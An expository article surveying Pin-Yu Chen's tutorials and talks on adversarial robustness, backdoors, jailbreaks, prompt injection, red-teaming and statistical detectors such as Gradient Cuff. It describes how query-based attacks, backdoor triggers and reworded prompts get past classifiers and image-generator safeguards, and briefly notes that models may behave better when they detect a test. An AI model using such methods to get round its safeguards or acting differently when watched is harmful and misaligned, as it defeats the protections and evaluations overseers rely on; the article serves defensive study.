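# Pin-Yu Chen's tutorials, talks and public statements on trustworthy and safe AI

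## What have Pin-Yu Chen's tutorials taught?

Pin-Yu Chen is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and chief scientist of IBM's AI research collaboration with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Chen is also a principal investigator at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. With Cho-Jui Hsieh of the University of California, Los Angeles, Chen wrote the book *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* (2022). In 2023 Chen won the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). According to a biography from DEEC, the electrical engineering department of Técnico in Lisbon, Chen won the award for work that turned trust, robustness and safety into "rigorous algorithmic procedures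 and computable metrics".

Since 2018 Chen has taught this subject in tutorials, which are lectures lasting a few hours, at the main conferences on machine learning, computer vision and signal processing. The early tutorials were mostly about image classifiers. From 2022 they turned to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Later tutorials covered generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or other content.

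### Basic terms

The abstract of a 2021 tutorial, which IBM Research hosts, describes an image classifier that correctly recognises a photograph of a bagel but labels it a grand piano after a change so slight that a person still sees a bagel. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs in the worst case, when someone chooses its inputs or training data to make it fail.

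Standard accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right, is different from robustness. Chen (2021), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning*, a set of slides for a summer school in Taipei, cited a 2018 benchmark of 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The benchmark showed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Because it compares finished models, it does not prove that accuracy itself reduces robustness, but it does show that a model's accuracy score is not enough to determine how robust it is.

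*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) sorts attacks by when the attacker intervenes. During training, an attacker can poison the data so that the finished model does badly on new inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is stealthier, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture, to some training examples and changes their labels. The resulting model handles ordinary inputs correctly but assigns any input with the trigger to the class the attacker chose. After training, an attacker can still alter the inputs in an evasion attack, the type that uses adversarial examples.

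Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include the model's confidence in each class or only the predicted label.

### Attack, defence and verification

Chen's first tutorials, at the IEEE Big Data conference in 2018 and the data-mining conference KDD in 2019, covered a single technique, zeroth-order optimisation, and its use against neural networks. The technique improves a quantity step by step without access to its gradient, the list of slopes describing how the quantity changes with each input number. Chen and Liu (2020) taught it again in *Zeroth Order Optimization*, a tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Sijia Liu was then Chen's colleague at the MIT-IBM lab.

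Chen also gave broader courses the same year at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, and ECCV, another computer-vision conference. Chen (2020) organised the ICASSP course around "three fundamental pillars". Attack means generating adversarial examples to assess robustness. Defence means detecting such inputs or training the model to withstand them. Verification means measuring or proving robustness without relying on any particular attack.

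An invented example shows how the three fit together. Suppose a model takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 3a + 4b − 5. A positive score means "bagel" and a negative one means "piano". At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the label is "bagel". The points with a score of zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. The distance from (2, 1) to that line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4). That length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 5/5 = 1, and no change shorter than 1 can flip the label. The shortest path to the boundary ends at (1.4, 0.2), and going any further in the same direction changes the label to "piano".

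An attacker who changes only a must lower it by more than 5/3, or about 1.67, to change the label. Using that attack to measure the model's robustness would overstate it by two thirds, because the true distance is 1. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the true distance. A verifier gives a lower limit by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. A defender tries to move the boundary away from the point. Multiplying the whole formula by ten, to 30a + 40b − 50, makes the model more confident but no more robust, because the score and the length of the weight vector both grow tenfold and the distance is still 1.

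How distance is measured also matters. If the attacker may shift both numbers at once, each by up to the same amount, a shift of just over 5/7 is enough. A guarantee therefore holds only for the kind of change the verifier considered.

In a deep network the boundary is curved and the input has thousands of dimensions, so no simple formula gives the distance. A white-box attacker follows the gradient. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient. ZOO, an attack that Chen published with colleagues in 2017, queries the model once with one input number slightly raised and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divides the difference between the two outputs by the difference between the two inputs. In the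 toy example, four such queries are enough to find the weights 3 and 4. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so a full estimate would take more than half a million queries. Much later research tried to reduce the number of queries, and Chen reports that a successor, AutoZOOM, saved millions of them.

Chen taught that a defence counts as robust only if an attacker who knows exactly how it works still cannot break it. Adversarial training comes closest to this standard. Each training step finds the most damaging allowed change to each example, then trains the model on the altered examples. Chen considered the method effective but hard to scale, and said it significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. Chen also taught that advanced attacks had bypassed many of the defences that transform inputs or screen out suspicious ones.

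Verification tools such as CROWN, which Chen developed with colleagues, take a permitted range for every input number and calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take. If the lowest possible score for "ostrich" is still higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the range can alter the answer. Repeating the calculation with wider and narrower ranges gives the largest change the tool can certify. This may be much smaller than the smallest change that would actually alter the answer, because exact verification of large networks is, in Chen's words, "computationally impractical". CLEVER, another of the group's tools, works on larger networks, but it gives a statistical estimate of that smallest change, without a guarantee.

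### The 2021 checklist for defences

Chen and Sayak Paul's 2021 CVPR tutorial shifted the emphasis to practice. Their announcement, *Our tutorial on Practical Adversarial Robustness at CVPR* (2021), describes a course on how to carry out and mitigate attacks, with code for participants to run.

Two months later, for a panel at the Taipei summer school, Chen drew a flow chart for researchers who believed they had found a new defence. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, include it among their slides under the title "Should I publish my defense against adversarial examples?" It contains six questions:

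- Has the author tested the defence against a white-box attack such as PGD?
- Has the author tested it on AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks?
- Does it rely on gradient obfuscation, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain?
- Is it provably robust?
- Does it outperform randomized smoothing, a method that derives a guarantee from the model's answers to many noisy copies of an input?
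- Does accuracy on unaltered inputs drop?

Two of the chart's end points read "Don't publish". Another box carries the remark "There is no free lunch".

The questions about AutoAttack and gradient obfuscation concern a common mistake. A defence that hides the gradient can defeat every attack that follows gradients, so its inventor may conclude that the model is robust. But the decision boundary has not moved, and an attacker can still cross it by estimating the gradient from queries or by borrowing adversarial examples from a similar model. Chen's slides for the same panel give the lesson as "All empirical defenses are vulnerable." An empirical defence is one supported only by the failure of the attacks tried so far. Taken literally, the sentence is hard to reconcile with Chen's own description of adversarial training, an empirical method, as effective, so it makes better sense as a warning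 that such results are provisional. Proofs of robustness are also limited, since they cover only the kinds of change that the verifier specified.

### Attack methods put to good use

In February 2022, Chen gave a two-hour tutorial, "Adversarial Machine Learning for Good", at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2023) lists no co-presenter. The tutorial took its title from a workshop talk the year before, in which Chen (2021) presented model reprogramming, a way to give an existing model a new task without changing its parameters.

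The method adapts a technique used in attacks on models. It looks for one pattern that, added to every input of the new task, makes the model produce useful answers, much as an attacker looks for a change to the input that produces a wrong one. In one experiment from the summer-school slides, Chen and colleagues fed an image classifier maps of brain activity from 503 people with autism and 531 without. They assigned several of the classifier's old classes to each new one, so the scores for tench, goldfish and hammerhead were combined to represent "autism". Zeroth-order optimisation can find the pattern from queries alone, so the method also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. The group tried it on Microsoft's Custom Vision service.

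### Three kinds of robustness in foundation models

Chen, Liu and Paul taught "Foundational Robustness of Foundation Models" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on December 5, 2022. The programme included lectures on image models and code models, a live coding exercise and a panel (NeurIPS, 2022). Chen (2025) reuses the theoretical part in the slides for *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI* and credits it to this tutorial.

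The formal description divides a model into two parts. An encoder, φ, turns raw data into a list of features, and its developer trains it in advance on a very large dataset. A linear head, w, turns those features into an answer for one task. Together they make up the model's parameters, θ = {φ, w}, and f_θ(x) is the model's answer to an input x. A user who adapts the model can either freeze the encoder and train only the head, which is called linear probing, or train both parts further on a smaller dataset, which is called full fine-tuning.

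The tutorial then set three separate demands:

- **Adversarial robustness:** if x′ is a slightly altered version of x, the answer should stay the same, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).
- **Generalisation to shifted data:** if x′ comes from a shifted version of the data the model learned from, the answer should again survive the change.
- **Detection of unknown inputs:** if x′ comes from a new or quite different domain, the answer should be "unknown".

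The toy classifier shows why a model that meets one demand can still fail another. Suppose its formula is the linear head, with a and b as two features from an encoder. The safe distance of 1 now applies to the features, and the encoder may turn an invisible change in a picture into a much larger change in a and b. A proof about the head alone therefore doesn't show that the whole classifier is robust. An input far from anything in the training data, with features (200, 100), has a score of 995 and lies 199 from the boundary, so small changes to its features won't alter the label "bagel". But if the input is an X-ray, that label is meaningless and the right answer was "unknown".

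Generalisation and detection also conflict when an input is unlike the training data, because generalisation requires the model to answer as usual and detection requires it not to answer. The formal description does not specify how large a shift must be before the model should stop answering, so whoever deploys the model has to decide.

### AI Model Inspector and AI maintenance

Chen's talks repeatedly contrast "how we develop AI" with "how we deploy AI". Developers train and test a model on tidy data they chose themselves. Once deployed, the model faces changed conditions and people who want it to fail. Chen's main evidence that industry was unprepared is a 2020 survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems. The sample is small and predates the spread of generative AI. Chen also cites the consultancy Gartner's forecast that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022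 would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. A longer quotation in the 2021 slides limits the forecast to attacks on AI systems, which makes it a far weaker claim.

Chen proposes regular inspection as the remedy. Chen's *AI Model Inspector* (2022) defined this as an automated pipeline that "proactively and continuously" finds and mitigates hidden risks, from data collection through training and testing to deployment. The long-term goal was to make such checks as reliable, standard and easy as car inspections. In 2023 Chen and Payel Das, also of IBM, published a paper on the subject, "AI Maintenance: A Robustness Perspective", in the IEEE's *Computer* magazine. The work has four parts: active testing to find faults, hardening to repair them, threat detection, and evaluation for governance.

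Backdoors make the best case for it. Suppose a stranger publishes a free classifier with 95% accuracy. A hidden trigger would not lower that figure, so an ordinary test cannot reveal it. Chen's group built a detector that needs only one clean example per class. For the repair, they take two trained models, which may both be tampered with, and treat their parameters, ω₁ and ω₂, as the ends of a curve:

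φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Here φ(t) is a complete set of model parameters, and θ is a bend in the curve that the repairer adjusts with a small set of trusted data. Models from the interior of the curve kept high accuracy on clean inputs, while the trigger largely stopped working. Pruning the suspect model and then fine-tuning it left the backdoor active far more often, and training from scratch removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy. Unlike a garage checking a car for wear that engineers understand, a model inspector has to anticipate attackers who know how the inspection works.

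### From robustness to generative AI

Chen gave the CVPR tutorial *Trustworthy AI in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) with a researcher from Arizona State University and the chip maker NVIDIA. Robustness was now one topic alongside privacy, misuse and AI ethics, and the examples included an image generator that may produce sexual or private material. In February 2024, the tutorial at AAAI (2024) covered zeroth-order optimisation again, this time as a way to fine-tune large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, with less memory, and to improve prompts for services that reveal no gradients.

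Chen's tutorials added new terms when they began to cover generative models. Safety alignment trains a model to follow intended values, including refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Red-teaming is testing a system by looking for ways to make it fail, and a guardrail is any mechanism that detects or blocks unsafe inputs, outputs or model changes.

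Chen was one of four presenters at AAAI in 2026. *Towards Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Generative Foundation Models*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, divided responsibility into safety, privacy, robustness, truthfulness, fairness and machine ethics, so the whole subject of the 2020 courses had become one of six headings. Chen's own talks were narrower. *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, a half-hour webinar for the IEEE Signal Processing Society on October 21, 2026, covered computational safety, Chen's name for the safety problems that can be written as statistical tests.

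## How does Chen relate AI safety to AI security, and what is red-teaming for?

Until 2023, Chen's talk titles were mostly about robustness, attacks and defences. The word "safety" first appeared in the title of a keynote at IJCAI in August 2023. By 2025, Chen was presenting attacks on AI systems as one part of AI safety, although many researchers would classify them as security.

### The earlier statements

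Chen's most detailed early statement is an interview in TechTalks' *Robust AI* (2019). He illustrated robustness with a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign in varied conditions and when someone has tampered with it.

The interview covered two papers by Chen's group. One presented AutoZOOM, the attack that needs only a model's outputs. It used about 200,000 queries to make a classifier mistake the bagel for a piano, compared with 1.16 million for the previous method. TechTalks put the price of online image recognition at around a dollar per thousand queries, so the cost of attacking that one picture fell from about $1,160 to $200. Chen acknowledged that people with malicious aims might find the technique useful. The other paper presented CNN-Cert, a verification tool for the type of network common in image recognition. It issues a separate certificate for each picture, because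 some pictures are easier to manipulate than others. Chen hoped that such certificates would lead to standards that models must meet before release.

In 2019, Chen was already treating accidents and attacks together as robustness problems. He also argued that a deployed model encounters conditions absent from its training data, so it must be "robust to perturbations from the environment as well as adversaries".

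Other material from those years used the language of computer security. IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world* called for "hacker-proof" deep learning and compared AI models with cars, which go through collision tests and safety certification before sale. An IBM video with Chen, probably from December 2021, is titled "How to make AI hack-proof". *Adversarial Robustness and Privacy*, a topic page, lists Chen's post "Securing AI systems with adversarial robustness". Chen was also a guest in the first season of a podcast on machine-learning security, according to The MLSecOps Podcast's *AI/ML Security in Retrospect*. A TechTalks (2023) review of Chen and Hsieh's book listed the subject's main components as attacks, defence, certification and applications.

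### Chen's definition of AI safety

In a 2025 talk for FAR.AI, an organisation that researches AI safety and runs events on it, Chen said audience members would give very different answers if asked what safety meant. Chen's own version was research on "the operational risks and challenges associated with social and technology robustness". Most of the work is understanding and preventing the possible harms of frontier models, the most capable ones, before the public gets access. Chen again blamed the gap between development and deployment, saying that developers assume "no one tries to break our model".

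Chen's definition includes people who try to break a model, since they are adversaries in the ordinary security sense. Chen mentions misuse explicitly in two later statements. In slides from October 2025, Chen describes the aim as reducing "potential harm and risk of misuse". *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2026), which Chen wrote alone, opens by describing AI safety as research to prevent "the harm and misuse" of frontier AI.

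Some of the paper's examples of misuse, such as jailbreaking a chatbot, involve defeating a protection that the developer put there. Others may not, such as using an image generator to make a deepfake (a realistic fake picture or recording), because the tool is working normally. Chen counts both kinds as safety problems, along with unintended harm.

### Separating safety from security

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which Chen co-wrote with 24 others, distinguishes the two disciplines by what they protect. Safety work usually protects the outside world from harm by the system, while security work usually protects the system from malicious people. Other industries have long made the same division. Negotiators of nuclear treaties, for instance, dealt with accidents and sabotage separately. In the United States, a National Science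 Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on adversaries, which the defence research agency DARPA funded in a separate programme.

The two disciplines also estimate risk differently. Accidents are fairly stable over time, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data, but attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker may be able to trigger a failure at will, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. If a chatbot answers ten million ordinary questions a day, such a failure occurs about ten times a day. One person who knows the trigger could cause ten failures in a few minutes, and nobody could have predicted this from the average failure rate.

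This distinction helps answer critics who said that jailbreaks hardly mattered because the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gave were too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is itself worth protecting, and that breaking it is a security failure even when the resulting harm is moderate. They add that studying such failures prepares developers for more powerful models. The critics' argument depended on the weakness of the models of the time, so it becomes less convincing as models improve.

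Qi and colleagues mainly recommend that anyone managing AI risk explicitly include both objectives, whatever names they use. Otherwise, researchers may call for "AI safety" rules that they intend to cover attacks, while legislators who use the term more narrowly leave attacks out. Chen's own broad definition could be misunderstood in this way. Qi and colleagues also want evaluators to judge a safeguard separately against accidents and against attacks, because safety alignment that a jailbreak can defeat can still prevent a good deal of accidental harm.

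Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering accidental failures and security covering deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Guarding against random noise on the line is a safety problem, and Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. Guarding against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, is a security problem. Eve can simply compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. By the same distinction, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, and one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem.

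The division is useful in practice because checksums and secret keys are different tools. But intent is often hard to establish. Qi and colleagues mention people who type hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's guardrails with or without the user intending it, and an engineer who examines the weakened model may be unable to tell whether the user meant to do it.

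Deepfakes are also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as resilience to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Someone who asks an unguarded image generator for a deepfake intends the harm but does not attack the system, so neither definition clearly applies. But they place "intentional misusers" under security in a diagram, which suggests they would count this case as security. Chen's definition clearly covers it, but gives less guidance about which experts should deal with it.

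Chen's definition also starts from a different place than much of the field. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, that a future superintelligent system might harm humanity. Chen came to the subject from work on classifiers that fail under attack, and the definition focuses on models that companies are about to release.

### Must guardrails be built from scratch?

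If attacks belong to safety, then years of research on attacking and defending classifiers become relevant to it. Chen concludes that developers "don't (and shouldn't) need to" build guardrails for generative AI from scratch. Reusing earlier work would spare them old mistakes and shorten the development of tests and patches, and starting afresh becomes more expensive as models grow. In support, Chen's paper matches four older research topics with four newer ones:

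| Earlier machine learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Jailbreak prompt |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Biased or malicious instructions |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Alignment |
| Model reprogramming | Prompt injection |

Chen says the problems in each pair can be formulated using the same principles, so the older methods can be "easily extended". Some pairs support this much better than others.

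**Adversarial examples and jailbreaks.** Adversarial training, the defence that trains a model on the most damaging allowed changes, solves this problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the largest change allowed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the defender chooses the model's parameters θ to make that maximum loss as small as possible.

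The two-player structure also applies to chatbots. Chen and colleagues used it to develop Defensive Prompt Patch, text that a provider adds after the user's query to make jailbreaks less likely to work. The symbols ε and y are harder to apply. Chen's paper lists role-playing as a common type of jailbreak, and a long role-play need not be a small change to any ordinary request. A verifier may therefore have no original prompt to measure from, and so no distance to certify. There is also no single correct y, because acceptable refusals and harmful answers can both be worded in many ways.

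The closest older equivalent is an "unrestricted" adversarial example, which does not have to be a small change to an existing input. The slides for the 2021 panel in Taipei mention such examples alongside the question of how practical the field's assumptions about attackers are. A Microsoft team made a related point in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025): "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." Defences designed around gradients therefore address only some of the attacks a chatbot will face.

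Data poisoning and malicious instructions are the closest match, because in both cases harmful training examples produce a harmful model. Inspecting the data before training is a sensible precaution in either case. The damage can look different, however. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor, but a chatbot fine-tuned on harmful instructions may stop refusing harmful requests in general, which a simple test would reveal. A tool that searches for hidden triggers would not suit the second case.

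Alignment partly resembles out-of-distribution generalisation, in which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when conditions change. Chen describes alignment as teaching a model the values implicit in its alignment data and having it generalise beyond them. The generalising is similar in both cases, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English should also refuse it in Portuguese. Teaching values has no counterpart in the classifier's case, because somebody has to decide which values the data should contain, and a model could generalise perfectly from bad ones.

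Generalisation also differs between the two problems. The older problem requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes. A well-aligned chatbot should sometimes give opposite responses to requests that share most of their words. For example, it should tell a user which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, but refuse to recommend a mixture for hurting someone. Of the four pairs, this one supports Chen's argument the least.

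**Model reprogramming and prompt injection** both change a model's input, while leaving its parameters alone, so that it performs a task its developer did not plan. Their purposes are very different. Reprogramming is usually a way for a user to give a model a new job with few resources, as when Chen's group had an image classifier examine brain scans. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The defender has to work out whose instructions the model should obey, a question that hardly arises in reprogramming. Attention Tracker, one of the detectors Chen helped develop, looks for prompt injection in a language model's attention scores, which measure how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. It draws little on reprogramming. Chen's October 2025 slides include a version of the table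 without this pair.

Rando and colleagues took the opposing view in their 2025 paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Some of Chen's own remarks are consistent with that view. "It's not like a classifier, where you know the outcomes," Chen said of testing generative AI, according to CIO Influence. Chen added that a generative model can produce so many different outputs that testing it takes far more interaction. In the FAR.AI talk, Chen said that what counts as safe depends on how and where people use a model, so nobody can define it precisely in advance.

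These remarks are hard to reconcile with "easily extended". They are consistent with the more modest claim that developers should learn from earlier work, and its failures may be the most useful part. Researchers repeatedly announced defences for classifiers, only for stronger attacks to break those defences. A company that tests a new jailbreak filter only against existing jailbreaks would be repeating their mistake.

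### Red-teaming

Red-teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, where organisations hire specialists to attack their own systems before someone else does. Chen treats it as a form of adversarial learning, defined in Chen's paper as introducing a "virtual adversary" into the development and use of an AI system. The adversary can be another AI model, an optimisation algorithm, or a training environment that rewards the system for safe behaviour. In one arrangement, one language model attacks the system and another judges whether the attack has worked.

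Developers can use the virtual adversary at every stage. Before release, it helps them create benchmarks and find weaknesses. After patching the model, they can use it again to test whether the patch works. Chen's slides connect this cycle with the inspection and maintenance programme behind AI Model Inspector, and it continues for as long as the system is in use. For Chen, red-teaming therefore covers more than a team trying to break a chatbot in the weeks before its launch.

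Chen's slides introduce the subject with the sentence "Assessing potential risks is as important as mitigating known risks". Developers can fix only the faults that someone has found, and a safeguard may pass every existing test because the tests miss its faults. The slides illustrate this with Prompting4Debugging, a tool that Chen and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

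Prompting4Debugging tests image generators that already have safeguards. Some safeguards remove a concept, such as nudity, from what the model can draw. Others use a "negative prompt", which lists things to avoid, or steer the model away from unsafe content as it generates the picture. The researchers took prompts from existing safety benchmarks, including some that earlier evaluations had counted as safe, and used the tool to search for altered versions that would get past the safeguards. It found them for around half of the supposedly safe prompts.

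Suppose a safeguard correctly handles all 200 prompts in a benchmark. It scores 100%, yet by the slides' figure, a determined user could reword about 100 of them to get prohibited pictures. That does not mean half of all ordinary requests produce such pictures, because Prompting4Debugging measured how the safeguard copes with someone who keeps trying, while the benchmark used prompts as people first wrote them. This is the old difference between accuracy and robustness, so Chen's case for reusing earlier ideas is convincing here. After a later project on the same kind of safeguard, Chen concluded that most methods for making a model unlearn a concept "are not as reliable as we thought".

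Such tools are also useful to attackers, as Chen said of AutoZOOM in 2019. The argument for developing them anyway is that providers can fix weaknesses they know about, which holds only if they act on the results.

Other researchers have warned against expecting too much of red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature and found significant disagreement about what the term means. In their view, presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them. The Microsoft team, which had tested over 100 products, says that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so the scores can be compared. A red team's findings depend on its skill and how long it searches,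 so a short list of faults doesn't necessarily mean that a product is safe.

The Microsoft team also found that automation helps testers cover more risks but human judgement remains crucial. Chen's virtual adversary is largely automatic and can pursue only the failures that its judge recognises, whereas a person may notice a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for. Before release, both human and automated testers face the problem that a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it later does with the public.

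## How does Chen turn safety problems into statistical tests?

A red team looks for failures before a model is released. Once the public is using the model, its operator also has to decide, case by case, whether a prompt is an attack or a picture is fake. Chen proposes treating these decisions as hypothesis tests, which are standard in signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from noisy measurements. A radar operator, for example, uses a hypothesis test to decide whether an echo comes from an aircraft or is just noise.

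Chen first published this idea, computational safety, in February 2025. Chen presented it that year in the FAR.AI talk and in *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety*, an IBM session at ICML, and in 2026 revised *Computational Safety for Generative AI* for an ICML workshop on hypothesis testing. Chen claims only that "many" safety problems take this form.

### Hypotheses, thresholds and errors

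A binary test chooses between two statements, exactly one of which is true. The alternative hypothesis, H₁, is usually the thing the tester wants to detect, such as "this prompt is an attempted jailbreak". The null hypothesis, H₀, is that nothing is wrong. The tester calculates a number called the test statistic, s, from the data and compares it with a threshold, η. If high values of s are suspicious, the tester accepts H₁ whenever s is above η.

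The test can make two kinds of mistake, missing a real attack or flagging a legitimate prompt. Two rates describe its performance:

- **True positive rate:** attacks caught ÷ all attacks
- **False positive rate:** legitimate prompts flagged ÷ all legitimate prompts

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate prompts. AUROC measures a detector's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector more often rates the legitimate prompt as more suspicious.

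Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 prompts are malicious, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 90 malicious prompts but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

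### Six problems and a stand-in for the right answer

Chen's paper gives six examples of safety problems in this form:

| Problem | Alternative hypothesis (H₁) | Null hypothesis (H₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The input attempts to bypass guardrails | The input is legitimate |
| AI-generated content | An AI model generated the sample | The sample is real |
| Fine-tuning | The update compromises safety alignment | The update is legitimate |
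| Watermark | The sample carries a watermark | It carries none |
| Membership inference | The model's training included this sample | It did not |
| Data contamination | The model's training included this dataset | It did not |

Data contamination matters because a model that trained on a benchmark's questions will get a misleadingly high score on it.

Classical tests deal with questions that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, such as whether the average of some measurement has shifted. Safety questions are different because what counts as safe depends on how and where people use a model, as Chen said in the FAR.AI talk. A judge function, J(x, y), therefore stands in for the true answer, taking an input x and an output y and returning 0 or 1. When the judge is an AI model, Chen calls the procedure "generative hypothesis testing".

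Chen describes this as a feature of generative AI in general, but it affects the six problems unevenly. Whether a picture came from an image generator is a matter of fact. So is whether a company trained its model on a certain document, even if outsiders cannot find out. Researchers can test detectors for these problems on examples whose origin they know. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak, or an update compromises safety alignment, depends on what counts as unsafe, so these two problems most need a judge.

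The simplest judge searches the answer for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't" and counts the attack as a failure if it finds one. Chen points out that this would miss a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful help in an apologetic tone. An AI judge takes more account of context, but it may be biased, and its decisions are hard to explain.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) tested six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B-V1.5, an open chatbot, without any added defence. The success rate was 76.7% by keyword matching, 46.4% with GPT-4 as the judge, and 42.5% with Llama Guard 2, a model Meta built for such judgements. Part of the gap probably comes from answers that neither refuse nor help, such as a confused reply to an encoded request.

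### Gradient Cuff, step by step

Chen's main example of a jailbreak test is the detector from that 2024 paper, which is also called Gradient Cuff. It starts from the observation that a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a malicious prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The detector works in four steps:

1. It has the model answer the prompt N times, normally ten, and labels each answer Y = 1 if it contains a refusal phrase and Y = 0 if not.
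2. It calculates the non-refusal rate, f = 1 − (Y₁ + … + Y_N)/N. If f is below 0.5, it blocks the prompt, since the model itself usually refuses.
3. Otherwise, it slightly changes the prompt's embedding, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, and measures f again. It does this in P random directions, also normally ten.
4. It estimates from these measurements how steeply f changes around the prompt, and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

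The estimate uses zeroth-order optimisation, the technique from Chen's earliest tutorials, because keyword matching has no gradient to calculate directly. If E is the prompt's embedding, uᵢ a random direction and μ the size of the change, the estimated gradient is:

g = sum over i of [ (f(E + μuᵢ) − f(E)) / μ ] × uᵢ

The same change μuᵢ applies to every word, and the test statistic is the length of g.

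Suppose the model answers a jailbreak prompt nine times out of ten. Then f = 0.9, and the prompt passes the check in step 2. If the model answers only four times out of ten after a change of size μ = 0.02, the slope in that direction is (0.4 − 0.9)/0.02 = −25. If the model answers a harmless request for a poem every time, before and after the change, the slope is 0.

Chen's paper plots this difference for Vicuna, averaging over 100 prompts of each kind. The non-refusal rate stays close to 1 across the plot for ordinary prompts, but for jailbreaks it forms a peak that falls quickly in every direction. These jailbreaks came from GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a request and keeps adjusting the string until the model complies. Such a string may work only in nearly its exact form, which would explain the sharp peak.

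Hu and colleagues set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary prompts and choosing a value that would block no more than 5% of them, counting those blocked in step 2. With the step 2 check alone, Vicuna refused only 30% of malicious prompts, including those it would have refused without the check. The full procedure raised this to 74%. The rate ranged from 100% for requests written in Base64, a standard computer encoding, to 49% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Fragility under small changes therefore seems to reveal some attacks better than others.

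The description in Chen's 2026 paper appears to contain a sign error. It defines the judge's label 1 as a successful jailbreak, then puts that label into the formula for f and calls the result the non-refusal rate. If a model complied with a jailbreak eight times out of ten, the formula would give 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, although the non-refusal rate is 0.8. In the original paper, 1 means that the answer contains a refusal phrase, so the formula correctly gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Chen's plots match the original definition, so the error appears to affect only the explanation.

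### The Vicuna comparison

Chen treats safety and capability as a trade-off, because a detector that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak but make the chatbot useless. In Lisbon, according to DEEC, Chen illustrated "over-alignment" with Google's image generator, which in 2024 depicted people of different ethnicities even where this didn't fit the historical context.

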